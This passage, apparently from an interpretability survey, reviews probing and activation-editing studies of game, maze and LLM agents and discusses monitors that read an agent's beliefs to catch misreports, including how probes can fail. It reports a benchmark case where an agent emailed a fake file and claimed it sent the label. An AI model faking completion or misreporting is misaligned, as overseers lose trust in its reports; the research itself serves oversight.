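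The non-linear probe left some doubt, because a flexible enough probe can find a variable that the network doesn't have. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels was right on 99.6% of squares, while one for black and white reached only 75%. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that stage of the game gives 62%.

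The relabelling helps because a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. To recover its colour, a probe would have to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is. That combination is an "exclusive or", which no single direction can compute.

With linear directions, an edit needs only one addition at each layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction for the new value and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that had just flipped.

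The researchers knew the true colour of every disc, but the linear probe still failed at first because the network categorises the discs differently. An overseer with only the black-and-white probe might have wrongly concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board.

The same variables can also work in more than one version of the game. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned several sets of rules. Directions fitted on classic Othello edited the network's representation of the board in a variant called DelFlank nearly as well as directions fitted on DelFlank itself, although the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

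### A chess network trained on human games

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the linear edits of Othello boards had worked only on a network trained on random games, and gave poor results on one trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset, with about 130,000 games, was too small. He trained chess networks on 16 million human games written out as text. In the larger network, linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, with 13 possibilities for each, compared with 75% in an untrained copy.

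Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the text unchanged. Over 5,000 positions, the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from about 41% to 92%. The edit also made the other pawns less distinct in the decoded board, so it affected more than the removed piece.

The network also estimated the players' skill, which the text never stated. Karvonen represented this estimate as a direction and added it to the network's activations in games that began with 20 random moves. The network's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program, rose from 16.7% to 43.2%.

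### Opening and closing passages in a maze

Solving a maze requires knowing which neighbouring cells are connected. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested these connections one at a time. They wrote each maze as text, beginning with a shuffled list of its connections. Each connection is four tokens: a cell such as (1,2), an arrow, a neighbouring cell such as (1,3), and a semicolon. The start and target cells come next, and the network then outputs the path cell by cell. The mazes have no loops, so each has exactly one solution.

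Spies and colleagues studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the text. Stan learns a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which represents the distances between tokens.

Both networks start to build a map in their first layer, whose attention mechanism consists of several units called attention heads. At each semicolon, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend to the token one or three positions back, where the two connected cells appear. The networks thus store the connection at the semicolon. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads mainly covers the white cells and the other two mainly cover the black ones.

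Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer to find out how the networks store the maze. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction didn't change the networks' behaviour, so the autoencoder's features had kept the information the networks needed. They first looked for features that differed between mazes with and without a given connection. But a new connection can also change the solution, so this comparison also picked up features for the path. They then trained a decision tree, a classifier that works through yes-or-no questions, to tell from the features at a semicolon whether the text had just listed that connection.

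Terry represents each connection with one feature. Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues speculate that Stan doesn't fully separate its map of the maze from information about positions in the text. As a check on the features that the decision trees had picked out, they replaced the output of individual attention heads with its average over mazes that lacked the connection. This changed the features, so the heads help to build them.

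Next, the researchers added and removed connections by changing their features. To add one, they set its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and analysed those the network had solved before the change. An intervention succeeded if the network then wrote a path that fit the altered maze.

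Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest this is because the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible reason is that, after a removal, the names of both cells are still in the text, where later layers can access them.

All of Stan's removals failed for a simpler reason. Testing a removal requires a text that lists an extra connection, and Stan cannot handle texts with more connections than it saw in training, so these failures don't show whether switching off the feature would work. Additions worked in 35% of cases, although the resulting mazes had more connections than Stan could have read as text. Its path-finding can therefore use a connection that was not in the text.

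Stan's pair of features also explains an earlier failure. Researchers had found directions that decoded connections in maze networks with learned position vectors, but pushing along those directions didn't reliably change the path. A linear probe fits a single direction to whatever separates its examples. In a network like Stan, a push in that direction also changes the feature that all connections share. An intervention may therefore fail because it changes too much, even if the network uses the fact.

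### Plans in an agent that plays Sokoban

Othello-GPT, the chess networks and the maze solvers all learned by predicting text. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned by trial and error for reward. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no simulator for trying out moves. It keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers and updates them three times before every move.

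Bush and colleagues looked for two variables for each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Both variables describe what the agent will do, so they are plans rather than beliefs about the board. The researchers labeled the squares by letting the agent finish a level and then checking what it had done.

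Linear probes given only the 32 numbers for one square predicted both variables much better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behavior more accurately.

The interventions used levels designed with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each intervention added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the direction for the right first step to the start of the long one. It succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The interventions targeted the agent's own route in 200 levels and the route of a box in 200 others.

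| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Pushes of similar size using random probes sometimes diverted the agent too, and their success varied widely between probes, so the trained probes must be compared with them. The evidence is clearest for the box's route at layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded about 20 times as often as the random ones.

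A monitor could use these variables to detect where the agent is about to push a box, in time to prevent the push. It could not tell from them why the agent planned that push, because different beliefs can lead to the same plan.

### Learned simulators of video games

Some reinforcement-learning systems let an agent practise inside a simulator, a separate network that predicts how the game will respond to each action. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of these simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next frame's tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Neither simulator chooses actions or pursues a goal, so neither is an agent.

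Zhang took the true positions and scores from each game's memory and fitted linear probes to 10,000 frames per game. The Breakout results are $R^2$ values, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
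| Paddle position | 0.9989 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| Score | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The highest probe scores are the least informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs already give. For the paddle, raw pixels already give 0.9989, so the probe on IRIS can't show that the network computed the paddle's position. The scores for the ball are lower but more informative, because a linear probe can't recover the ball's position from raw pixels. Even so, most of the ball score in IRIS comes from the part that compresses the image, whose output already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position before the transformer processes it.

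Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probe directions at one layer in Breakout. Stronger pushes changed the predicted next tokens more, with correlations of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that IRIS uses the variables. But the experiment measured only the size of the change. It did not check whether a push towards "the ball is further left" made IRIS predict the ball further left. Stronger pushes along many unrelated directions might also change the predictions more. IRIS's variables are therefore well decoded but not yet causally validated in the sense used here.

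### Are these world models or patchworks of heuristics?

A successful edit shows that a network uses a variable on the inputs tested. The network may still lack a coherent model of its world and instead rely on many rules of thumb that work in familiar cases.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's world model is coherent. The network should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. Predicting legal next moves is a much weaker test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a network that ignored the board and chose columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

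The researchers trained transformers on driving directions between places in Manhattan. One network, trained on shortest routes, made almost only legal turns, and a linear probe on it identified the current intersection correctly 91% of the time. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two routes to the same place alike. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, the share was 8%. A monitor that tracked this network's location would have looked reliable as long as the routes included no detours.

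The training data made a large difference. A network trained on random walks through the same streets still produced valid routes when 10% of its turns were replaced. In Othello, the network trained on random games passed both coherence tests and handled detours, while the network trained on championship games failed.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, then asked whether networks rely on the state when they learn something new. They fine-tuned Othello networks on small datasets whose answers depended only on the board. A transformer already trained on Othello gave matching answers for two move sequences that led to the same board about 70% of the time, no more often than an untrained one. When networks were fine-tuned to predict the board itself, many of their wrong boards still had the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have recovered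 enough of the board to find legal moves, but not always the rest. Similarly, a transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, but when fine-tuned to predict forces, it implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

Studies of Othello-GPT's neurons support the same conclusion. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron, found by earlier researchers, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's after a move at A4 if B4 and C4 are occupied. They found that short rules like this describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They then switched off the neurons that detect one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell almost to zero in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with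 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The 7.7% figure is low, which suggests that the network has other ways to find the same moves.

However, heuristics and a board variable can coexist. The neuron for A4 follows a rule of thumb, but its output updates the board, which later layers use. Nanda and colleagues point out that an eight-layer transformer can't update the board one move at a time over 60 moves, so it has to find another method. According to a comment on the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a collection of partial rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. The network seems to use shortcuts alongside the board. Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves for late-game positions at an earlier layer than the complete board, but edits to the board still worked in those positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

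In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the world-model view with evidence from seven language models, which all learned similar features of the board. They matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. But accurate decoding can't settle the dispute, since the Manhattan network also had an accurate probe. The edits that produced correct moves on impossible boards are better evidence, because they test how the network behaves on boards it was never trained on.

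A monitor can be useful even if the agent lacks a complete world model. For example, a robot's variable for whether a door is locked could be reliable even if the robot has no coherent map of the building. But if networks keep only the information that their training task rewards, overseers should expect to find variables for facts that affect the agent's success, and may find none for other facts that matter to safety. They should also test each variable after unusual sequences of events, such as when the robot has reached the door by a route it would never choose.

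### What made these cases easy

In all of these games, researchers could list the world-state variables before they began. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and a seven-by-seven maze has 84 possible connections. The true values were easy to obtain, because a short program can compute the board from the moves, and an Atari game stores the ball's position in memory. Nanda and colleagues could train their probes on 3.5 million labelled games.

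The rules also determine what should happen after an edit. A program can list the new legal moves if a disc changes colour, or find the new route if a passage opens in a maze. Few facts about a building or a company's computer system have consequences so easy to calculate.

The networks also had nearly all the relevant information in their inputs. The list of moves determines the Othello board, the text lists every connection in the maze, and the Sokoban agent sees the whole level. The beliefs decoded from the networks were therefore usually true. The false ones came mostly from the researchers' edits, not from misleading evidence such as the red light above the robot's door.

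Even in Othello, detectors perform worse without labels. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, inserted illegal moves into games and tried to detect them from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves accurately. A detector without labels, which measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using features from the best of eight sparse autoencoders raised this to 75%.

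## Whether language-model agents hold a readable picture of their environment

Othello-GPT and the maze solvers each learned one kind of world from a very large number of examples. A general language model learns about a new environment from its prompt and may need only a few facts about it. A monitor can read a world-state variable only if the model has already computed it and stored it where a probe can find it.

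### A map decoded from GPT-OSS-20B

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a goal. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and from empty rooms to mazes with no loops. The prompt shows the whole grid as text, with one token per cell. The model reasons in writing, then chooses one move: up, down, left or right. A search program computes the shortest routes, so the researchers can mark every move as right or wrong.

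They then tried to decode the model's picture of the grid, which they call a cognitive map. They recorded activations at three formatting tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the reasoning. These tokens are the same for every grid, so any information their activations carry about the grid must have come from earlier tokens. The probe takes the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and labels the cell as wall, open space, agent, goal or padding. Repeating this for every cell produces the map.

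A non-linear probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly, and its best result was 75.7% on 11×11 grids. It found most of the agent and goal cells but also gave those labels to neighbouring cells, so the decoded agent is spread over several cells. The single most likely cell was still less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls. A linear probe labelled only 39% of cells correctly, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the model stores the map non-linearly.

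The design of the linear probe may explain much of that gap. For a cell at $(x, y)$, its score for the label $c$ has the form

$$s_c(x, y) = w_c \cdot h + a_c\,x + b_c\,y + d_c$$

The activations $h$ are the same for every cell of a grid, so they shift a label's score by the same amount in every cell. The cells that receive a given label therefore always form one straight-edged block. Because a maze's walls are scattered, such a probe cannot reproduce them, however the model stores the maze.

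A different linear design did much better on the same model. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear readout for each cell of a 5×5 grid, with the labels "free", "obstacle" and "not yet seen". On GPT-OSS-20B, these readouts labelled 96% of cells correctly and got the whole map right in 72% of cases. Always guessing the most common label for each position gets about 61% of cells and no complete maps right. Their task was easier, because the grid was smaller and the prompt kept an explicit record of the cells seen so far, but the result shows that a linear readout can recover a map from this model.

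In both experiments, the prompt already contained the facts that the probes recovered. The probes therefore show that the model brings these facts together at the end of the prompt, not that it infers hidden ones. Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which cells stayed hidden until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. The much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked and approached dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left further study of hidden cells for later work, although hidden facts are the ones an overseer most needs to read.

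### The map fades as the model reasons

When Arghal and colleagues read the map from the last tokens of the reasoning, just before the model gives its move, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The agent and the goal became harder to locate, but accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found the same pattern in a 9×9 grid where GPT-OSS-20B has to collect a key to get through a locked door. They tested their probes on states absent from the training data.

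| Fact decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Agent's position, exact | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Agent's position, within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The probes for the key and the door are linear, so they are close to what the monitoring proposal needs. Their perfect scores before the agent reasons are less impressive than they look, because the prompt states whether the agent has the key and shows the door.

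After reasoning, the agent's map was less readable, but its moves were no less sensible. Okcu and colleagues used the agent's past choices to estimate how much it valued each state. They then measured how far each move's value fell short of that of the best move, given the agent's decoded beliefs. The average shortfall dropped from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The estimate of the agent's values is rough, since it predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after.

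One possible explanation is that the model relies partly on its written reasoning to choose a move. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added the claim that the model's second choice was correct. This addition always switched the model's preferred move when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was above 95%. By contrast, pushing the activations of the last reasoning tokens along a direction associated with a move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push did.

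A monitor should therefore read facts about the grid at the end of the prompt and the agent's next move at the end of the reasoning. Facts that the agent works out while reasoning may need readings in between. The agent's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so a monitor that reads only at the end will often miss when the agent decided.

### Telling a false belief from a different goal

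The most useful result for monitoring comes from the agent's mistakes. Suppose the goal is to the right of the agent, but the agent moves down. It may want something other than the goal, or it may be wrong about where the goal is. If the decoded map puts the goal below the agent, the move is consistent with the second explanation.

Arghal and colleagues made this comparison for every move, with the non-linear probe applied before reasoning. On average across grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. This share depended strongly on wall density.

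| Wall density | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The decoded map explains the fewest mistakes in full mazes, where the agent makes the most. It also contains errors of its own. If it captured the agent's beliefs exactly, it should predict the agent's moves better than the true grid does, but it usually predicts them slightly worse. Most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid (87% on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest). In those cases, the probe most likely misread the agent.

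The 58% also needs a baseline. In an open room, two of the four moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves would fit an incorrect map by chance. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how many. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps explained more of the moves. But this share would rise for any map, because each extra position can make another move count as optimal.

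A move that is wrong on both maps doesn't necessarily mean the agent has a different goal. Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door in some grids. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. A probe for doors could test whether the agent wrongly believed there was a door.

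The agent may also fail to use what it has worked out. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to rank the four moves by how far each would leave the agent from the goal, based on the part of the map seen so far. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe picked a best move in over 99% of states, but in 37.5% of states the probe was right and the model chose a worse move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also describes beliefs that probes can decode but do not govern the model's actions. An overseer who finds that an agent represented the map correctly but made a wrong move should therefore consider whether it failed to use the map before suspecting a hidden goal.

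### Decoded but not causally validated

The evidence for the cognitive map is correlational. Arghal and colleagues intervened by copying activations between two runs in which the agent or the goal stood in different places and the correct moves differed. Copying at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether they copied the tokens of the grid or the tokens from which they had read the map. Copying at all layers changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing the grid's activations at every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, so this result doesn't identify a variable.

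Luo and colleagues had more success when they intervened on the value of moves. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had little effect. They then learned a different push from how activations changed between paired prompts in which one cell was either blocked or free. In later layers, this push shifted the model's preferences more consistently. Applied during play, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 58% to 64% on 100 maps, and that of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 14% to 30%. The best direction for reading a quantity may therefore be a poor one for changing it.

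Non-linear probes are even harder to validate because they provide no single direction to swap along. Sutter and colleagues also found that flexible non-linear maps can pass the swap test even on untrained networks. The separate linear readouts are therefore a better starting point for a monitor than the 70% map, although nobody has yet shown that GPT-OSS-20B uses them to choose its moves.

### Objects in boxes, and a state computed on demand

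A model that sees the complete grid in every prompt doesn't need to keep a record of past changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep such a record, using short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, describes up to 12 operations that add an object to a box, remove one, or move one to another box, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

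If the model updates the contents of all the boxes as it reads, a probe at the last word should recover them. Tang and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of 100 possible objects to predict which box held the object, if any. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% by chance. Simpler probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A third set could detect which objects the text had mentioned. The model therefore had information about which objects were mentioned, but it had worked out the contents of only the box in the question.

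The comparison is slightly uneven, because choosing among eight answers is harder than choosing between two. The 90% figure also overstates the probes' performance, since most mentioned objects are not in the named box. The simpler probes found 63% of the objects that were in it, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. Most of the readable state appeared only after the question. Similar probes applied earlier, at the box numbers inside the operations, found only 29% of the objects in the box just named, and only 13% of their positive answers were right.

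Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel once it reaches the question. If the model worked through them in order, layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

To recall which object someone has put into a box, the model uses groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Early heads link the box number to the object's position in the text. When the question names the box again, other heads attend to the earlier mention and pass the object's position on to the last word. A final group then finds the object at that position and raises its probability as the answer.

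These models did poorly on the task as the probing experiments posed it. Given only the text and the unfinished sentence, with no instructions or worked examples, CodeLlama-13B listed a box's exact contents less than a quarter of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 26% to 56% of the time, depending on the number of operations. The probes found the same pattern in the larger model, but a model that tracks boxes reliably might do so differently. Reliable tracking is still hard for current models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems into four levels of difficulty, and no pretrained model tested, including closed frontier models, robustly solved the third level.

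### The "remove" tag

Looking up an object's position cannot explain how the model leaves out removed objects. Tang and colleagues suspected that the model tags them, so they trained probes to classify an object as in a box, removed from it, or never there. For a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect the removal at the word "jar" and, more accurately, at the box number.

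They then erased this signal in one layer at a time and let the model answer. Erasing it at the word "jar" in an early layer brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. A monitor that read the more accurate signal, at the box number, would have read information that the model did not use.

The signal the model uses is tied to the object, whichever box it was in. The model has in effect recorded "the jar is gone" rather than "the jar is gone from Box 2". This shortcut gives the right answer in the original texts because no two boxes hold the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often each model left out an object that was still in the box.

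| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer repaired 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, but only 24% to 50% in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed in the third situation, so it must have some way to override the tag.

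If two identical keys hung on different hooks and someone took one, the tag might lead the robot to treat both as gone. A test in rooms with only one key would not reveal this error, because "the key is gone" and "the key is gone from this hook" are true in exactly the same cases there. The prediction is also a strong argument for studying mechanisms, because knowing which variable the model was using let Tang and colleagues find errors that the original test could not have shown.

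### Networks that do keep a running state

Some language models learn to track a changing state. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until a single rearrangement remains, so eight swaps take three rounds. The other first works out whether the overall rearrangement is even or odd, which rules out some of the possible orders, then uses the same kind of combination to choose among the rest.

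Tang and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the wording of their texts, which name every object an operation affects. A model can then answer by finding and copying the right name. After a series of swaps, no single line of the text contains the answer, so the model has to compute their combined effect.

Othello-GPT fits this explanation too. A list of moves doesn't include the colours of the discs, and the network needs the state of the board to predict every move. In the box task, by contrast, the question about the boxes comes only at the end of the text, so a model can delay the computation until then.

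An agent's situation lies between these cases. Each decision gives the agent a reason to compute the facts that bear on it, much as a question would. A robot about to go through a door has a reason to compute whether that door is locked, but not whether a fire exit at the other end of the building is locked. The overseer may still care about the fire exit and find no variable for it at that moment.

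### Representations that a model forms but does not use

A model can also form a picture of its environment but make little use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid that the models were not shown, then gave the models a long list of the words visited on a random walk across it. As the list grew, the activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until they reflected the layout of the grid. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two cells down", and asked them to apply it to a new word.

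The open-weight models mostly failed, getting about 40% correct on some of the easier 4×4 versions. Several did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a context if it can be decoded there but has no causal effect on the response.

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that examples in the prompt can change this. They placed fruit names on a grid and asked models to find the fruit two steps to the right. Before the real problem, they showed the models up to 32 solved problems, each with the fruits in different places. These could not reveal the answer, but they improved the predictions of nine models from seven families.

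The examples did not give the models a better map. A linear probe recovered which fruits were neighbours equally well with or without them. To test whether the models used the map more, the researchers erased it from the activations:

$$h' = h - P\,(h - \bar{h})$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector for one fruit, $\bar{h}$ is the average over all the fruits, and $P$ projects onto the map's subspace. The edit gives all the fruits the same position on the decoded map. The researchers compared how much this reduced performance with the effect of erasing a random subspace of the same size. The extra reduction from erasing the map was greater when the prompt contained solved problems, which is causal evidence that the model relied on the map more in those cases. Matsutani and colleagues add that this reliance explains only part of the improvement from solved examples, since the examples also help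 models rule out wrong answers.

The examples also changed which directions in activation space encoded the map. Probes fitted on prompts with solved problems could not decode the map from prompts without them, and accuracy fell as the difference in the number of examples between the fitting and test prompts grew. Adding a few examples to an agent's prompt could therefore make a monitor's probes fail, even though the agent still had the same map and was using it more. Overseers would need to refit and retest their probes whenever the prompt format changes.

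### Reading the answer to an appended question

If a model computes a fact only when something calls for it, the monitor may have to ask. It could do so on a copy of the run, without the agent's knowledge:

1. Pause the agent just before a decision and copy its context, with all the activations computed so far.
2. Add an unfinished sentence to the copy, such as "The door to the storeroom is".
3. Run the model over the added words and read the lock variable at the last one.
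4. Delete the copy and let the agent continue from the original context.

Attention carries information only forwards, so the question cannot change anything the model computed earlier, and the agent never receives the question. Each question adds a few tokens to process.

The overseer now has to decide in advance which facts to ask about, because the monitor no longer searches for a running record of the whole building. The probe also has to be fitted on activations that follow the same question, since the fruit map's movement suggests that a probe fitted on one format may fail on another. Different wordings should give the same reading, but a leading question, such as "The door is still locked, isn't it?", could influence the answer.

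A more serious difficulty is that the last word before an answer also carries information about what the model is about to say. Tang and colleagues read the contents of the box at that point, and their probes worked best near the final layers. In an honest model that answers correctly, the belief and the coming answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on honest answers might decode the lie when a model is about to lie. The overseer would then learn only what the model's answer already states. To separate belief from answer, researchers need training cases in which the model knows one thing and says another, and they should look for a signal in earlier layers, before the model settles on its words.

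Asking the question may also create the belief it is meant to measure. Someone asked how many windows their home has will usually count them in their head, because they have the information but not the number. Similarly, a robot might correctly complete "The door to the storeroom is" even if the lock played no part in its decision to drive there. It would then be wrong to treat the completion as a belief the robot had acted on, since it only shows what the robot can work out when asked.

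Okcu and colleagues found signs that GPT-OSS-20B holds a readable picture of its environment. For 15 states, they asked the model whether the cell on each side of the agent was blocked, and it always answered correctly. Probes on the activations from the original decision were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the activations came from before or after the reasoning. In three cases where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues warn that asking the model separately may bring out information it didn't use in the decision, and they leave these answers out of their measure of whether actions fit beliefs.

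An intervention could test whether the answer and the action depend on the same information. Researchers can edit a variable in the activations from before the question, which the copied run and the original share, and then continue both runs. Suppose the instructions mention that someone has taken the spare key. Erasing the "remove" tag at the word "key" should make the copied run answer that the key is on its hook and make the agent in the original run go to fetch it. If only the answer changes, it depends on information that the agent's decision did not use.

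Runs in which a misleading red light sends the robot to fetch the key are also a useful check here. If the reading after the question were "unlocked", the question would have prompted the model to reconsider the evidence, and the monitor would have missed the belief that led the robot to fetch the key.

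## How to detect a mismatch between what an agent believes and what it reports

Let $s$ be the true state of the lock, $b$ the decoded belief and $r$ the robot's report. The monitor raises an alarm whenever $b$ and $r$ differ, so it should raise no alarm for an honest mistake ($b$ differs from $s$, but $r$ equals $b$) and flag a misreport ($b$ equals $s$, but $r$ differs from both).

But $b$ is a measurement, so it can be wrong. The table therefore adds a column for the robot's actual belief, which nobody can observe directly.

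| Case | True state $s$ | Actual belief | Decoded belief $b$ | Report $r$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | unlocked | locked | locked | "locked" | no |
| Misreport | locked | locked | locked | "unlocked" | yes |
| Probe error, robot right | locked | locked | unlocked | "locked" | yes |
| Probe error, robot mistaken | locked | unlocked | locked | "unlocked" | yes |

If the overseer later finds that the door was locked, the third case looks like a probe error, because the report was true and the reading was false. Checking the lock can't distinguish the last case from the misreport, because the true state, decoded belief and report are the same in both. In the last case, the robot reported what it believed, but it appeared to be lying because the probe tracked the state of the lock instead of the robot's belief about it.

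A deployed monitor usually doesn't have $s$ either. It can only compare $b$ with $r$, and only when the robot mentions the lock. A sensible rule would raise an alarm only if the report makes a definite claim and the probe gives the opposite value a high probability, such as 90%.

### Checking reports against a log

The overseer often does have a record of an agent's own actions. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. They put the models under pressure in 477 versions of these tasks, for example with a corrupted file or a notice from someone in authority. A language model then judged each report against what the agent had done and observed by that point. An agent did not count as deceptive if it failed and admitted it.

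In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion. Across all the tasks, the judge found deception in none of the 472 Claude Opus 5 runs on which it could reach a verdict, and in 24.8% of the 459 such runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

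This method doesn't need access to activations, but it assumes an agent knows whatever its tools have shown it. It also can't check a claim about something the log doesn't record, such as the state of a lock, which the robot inferred from a red light.

### Propositional probes

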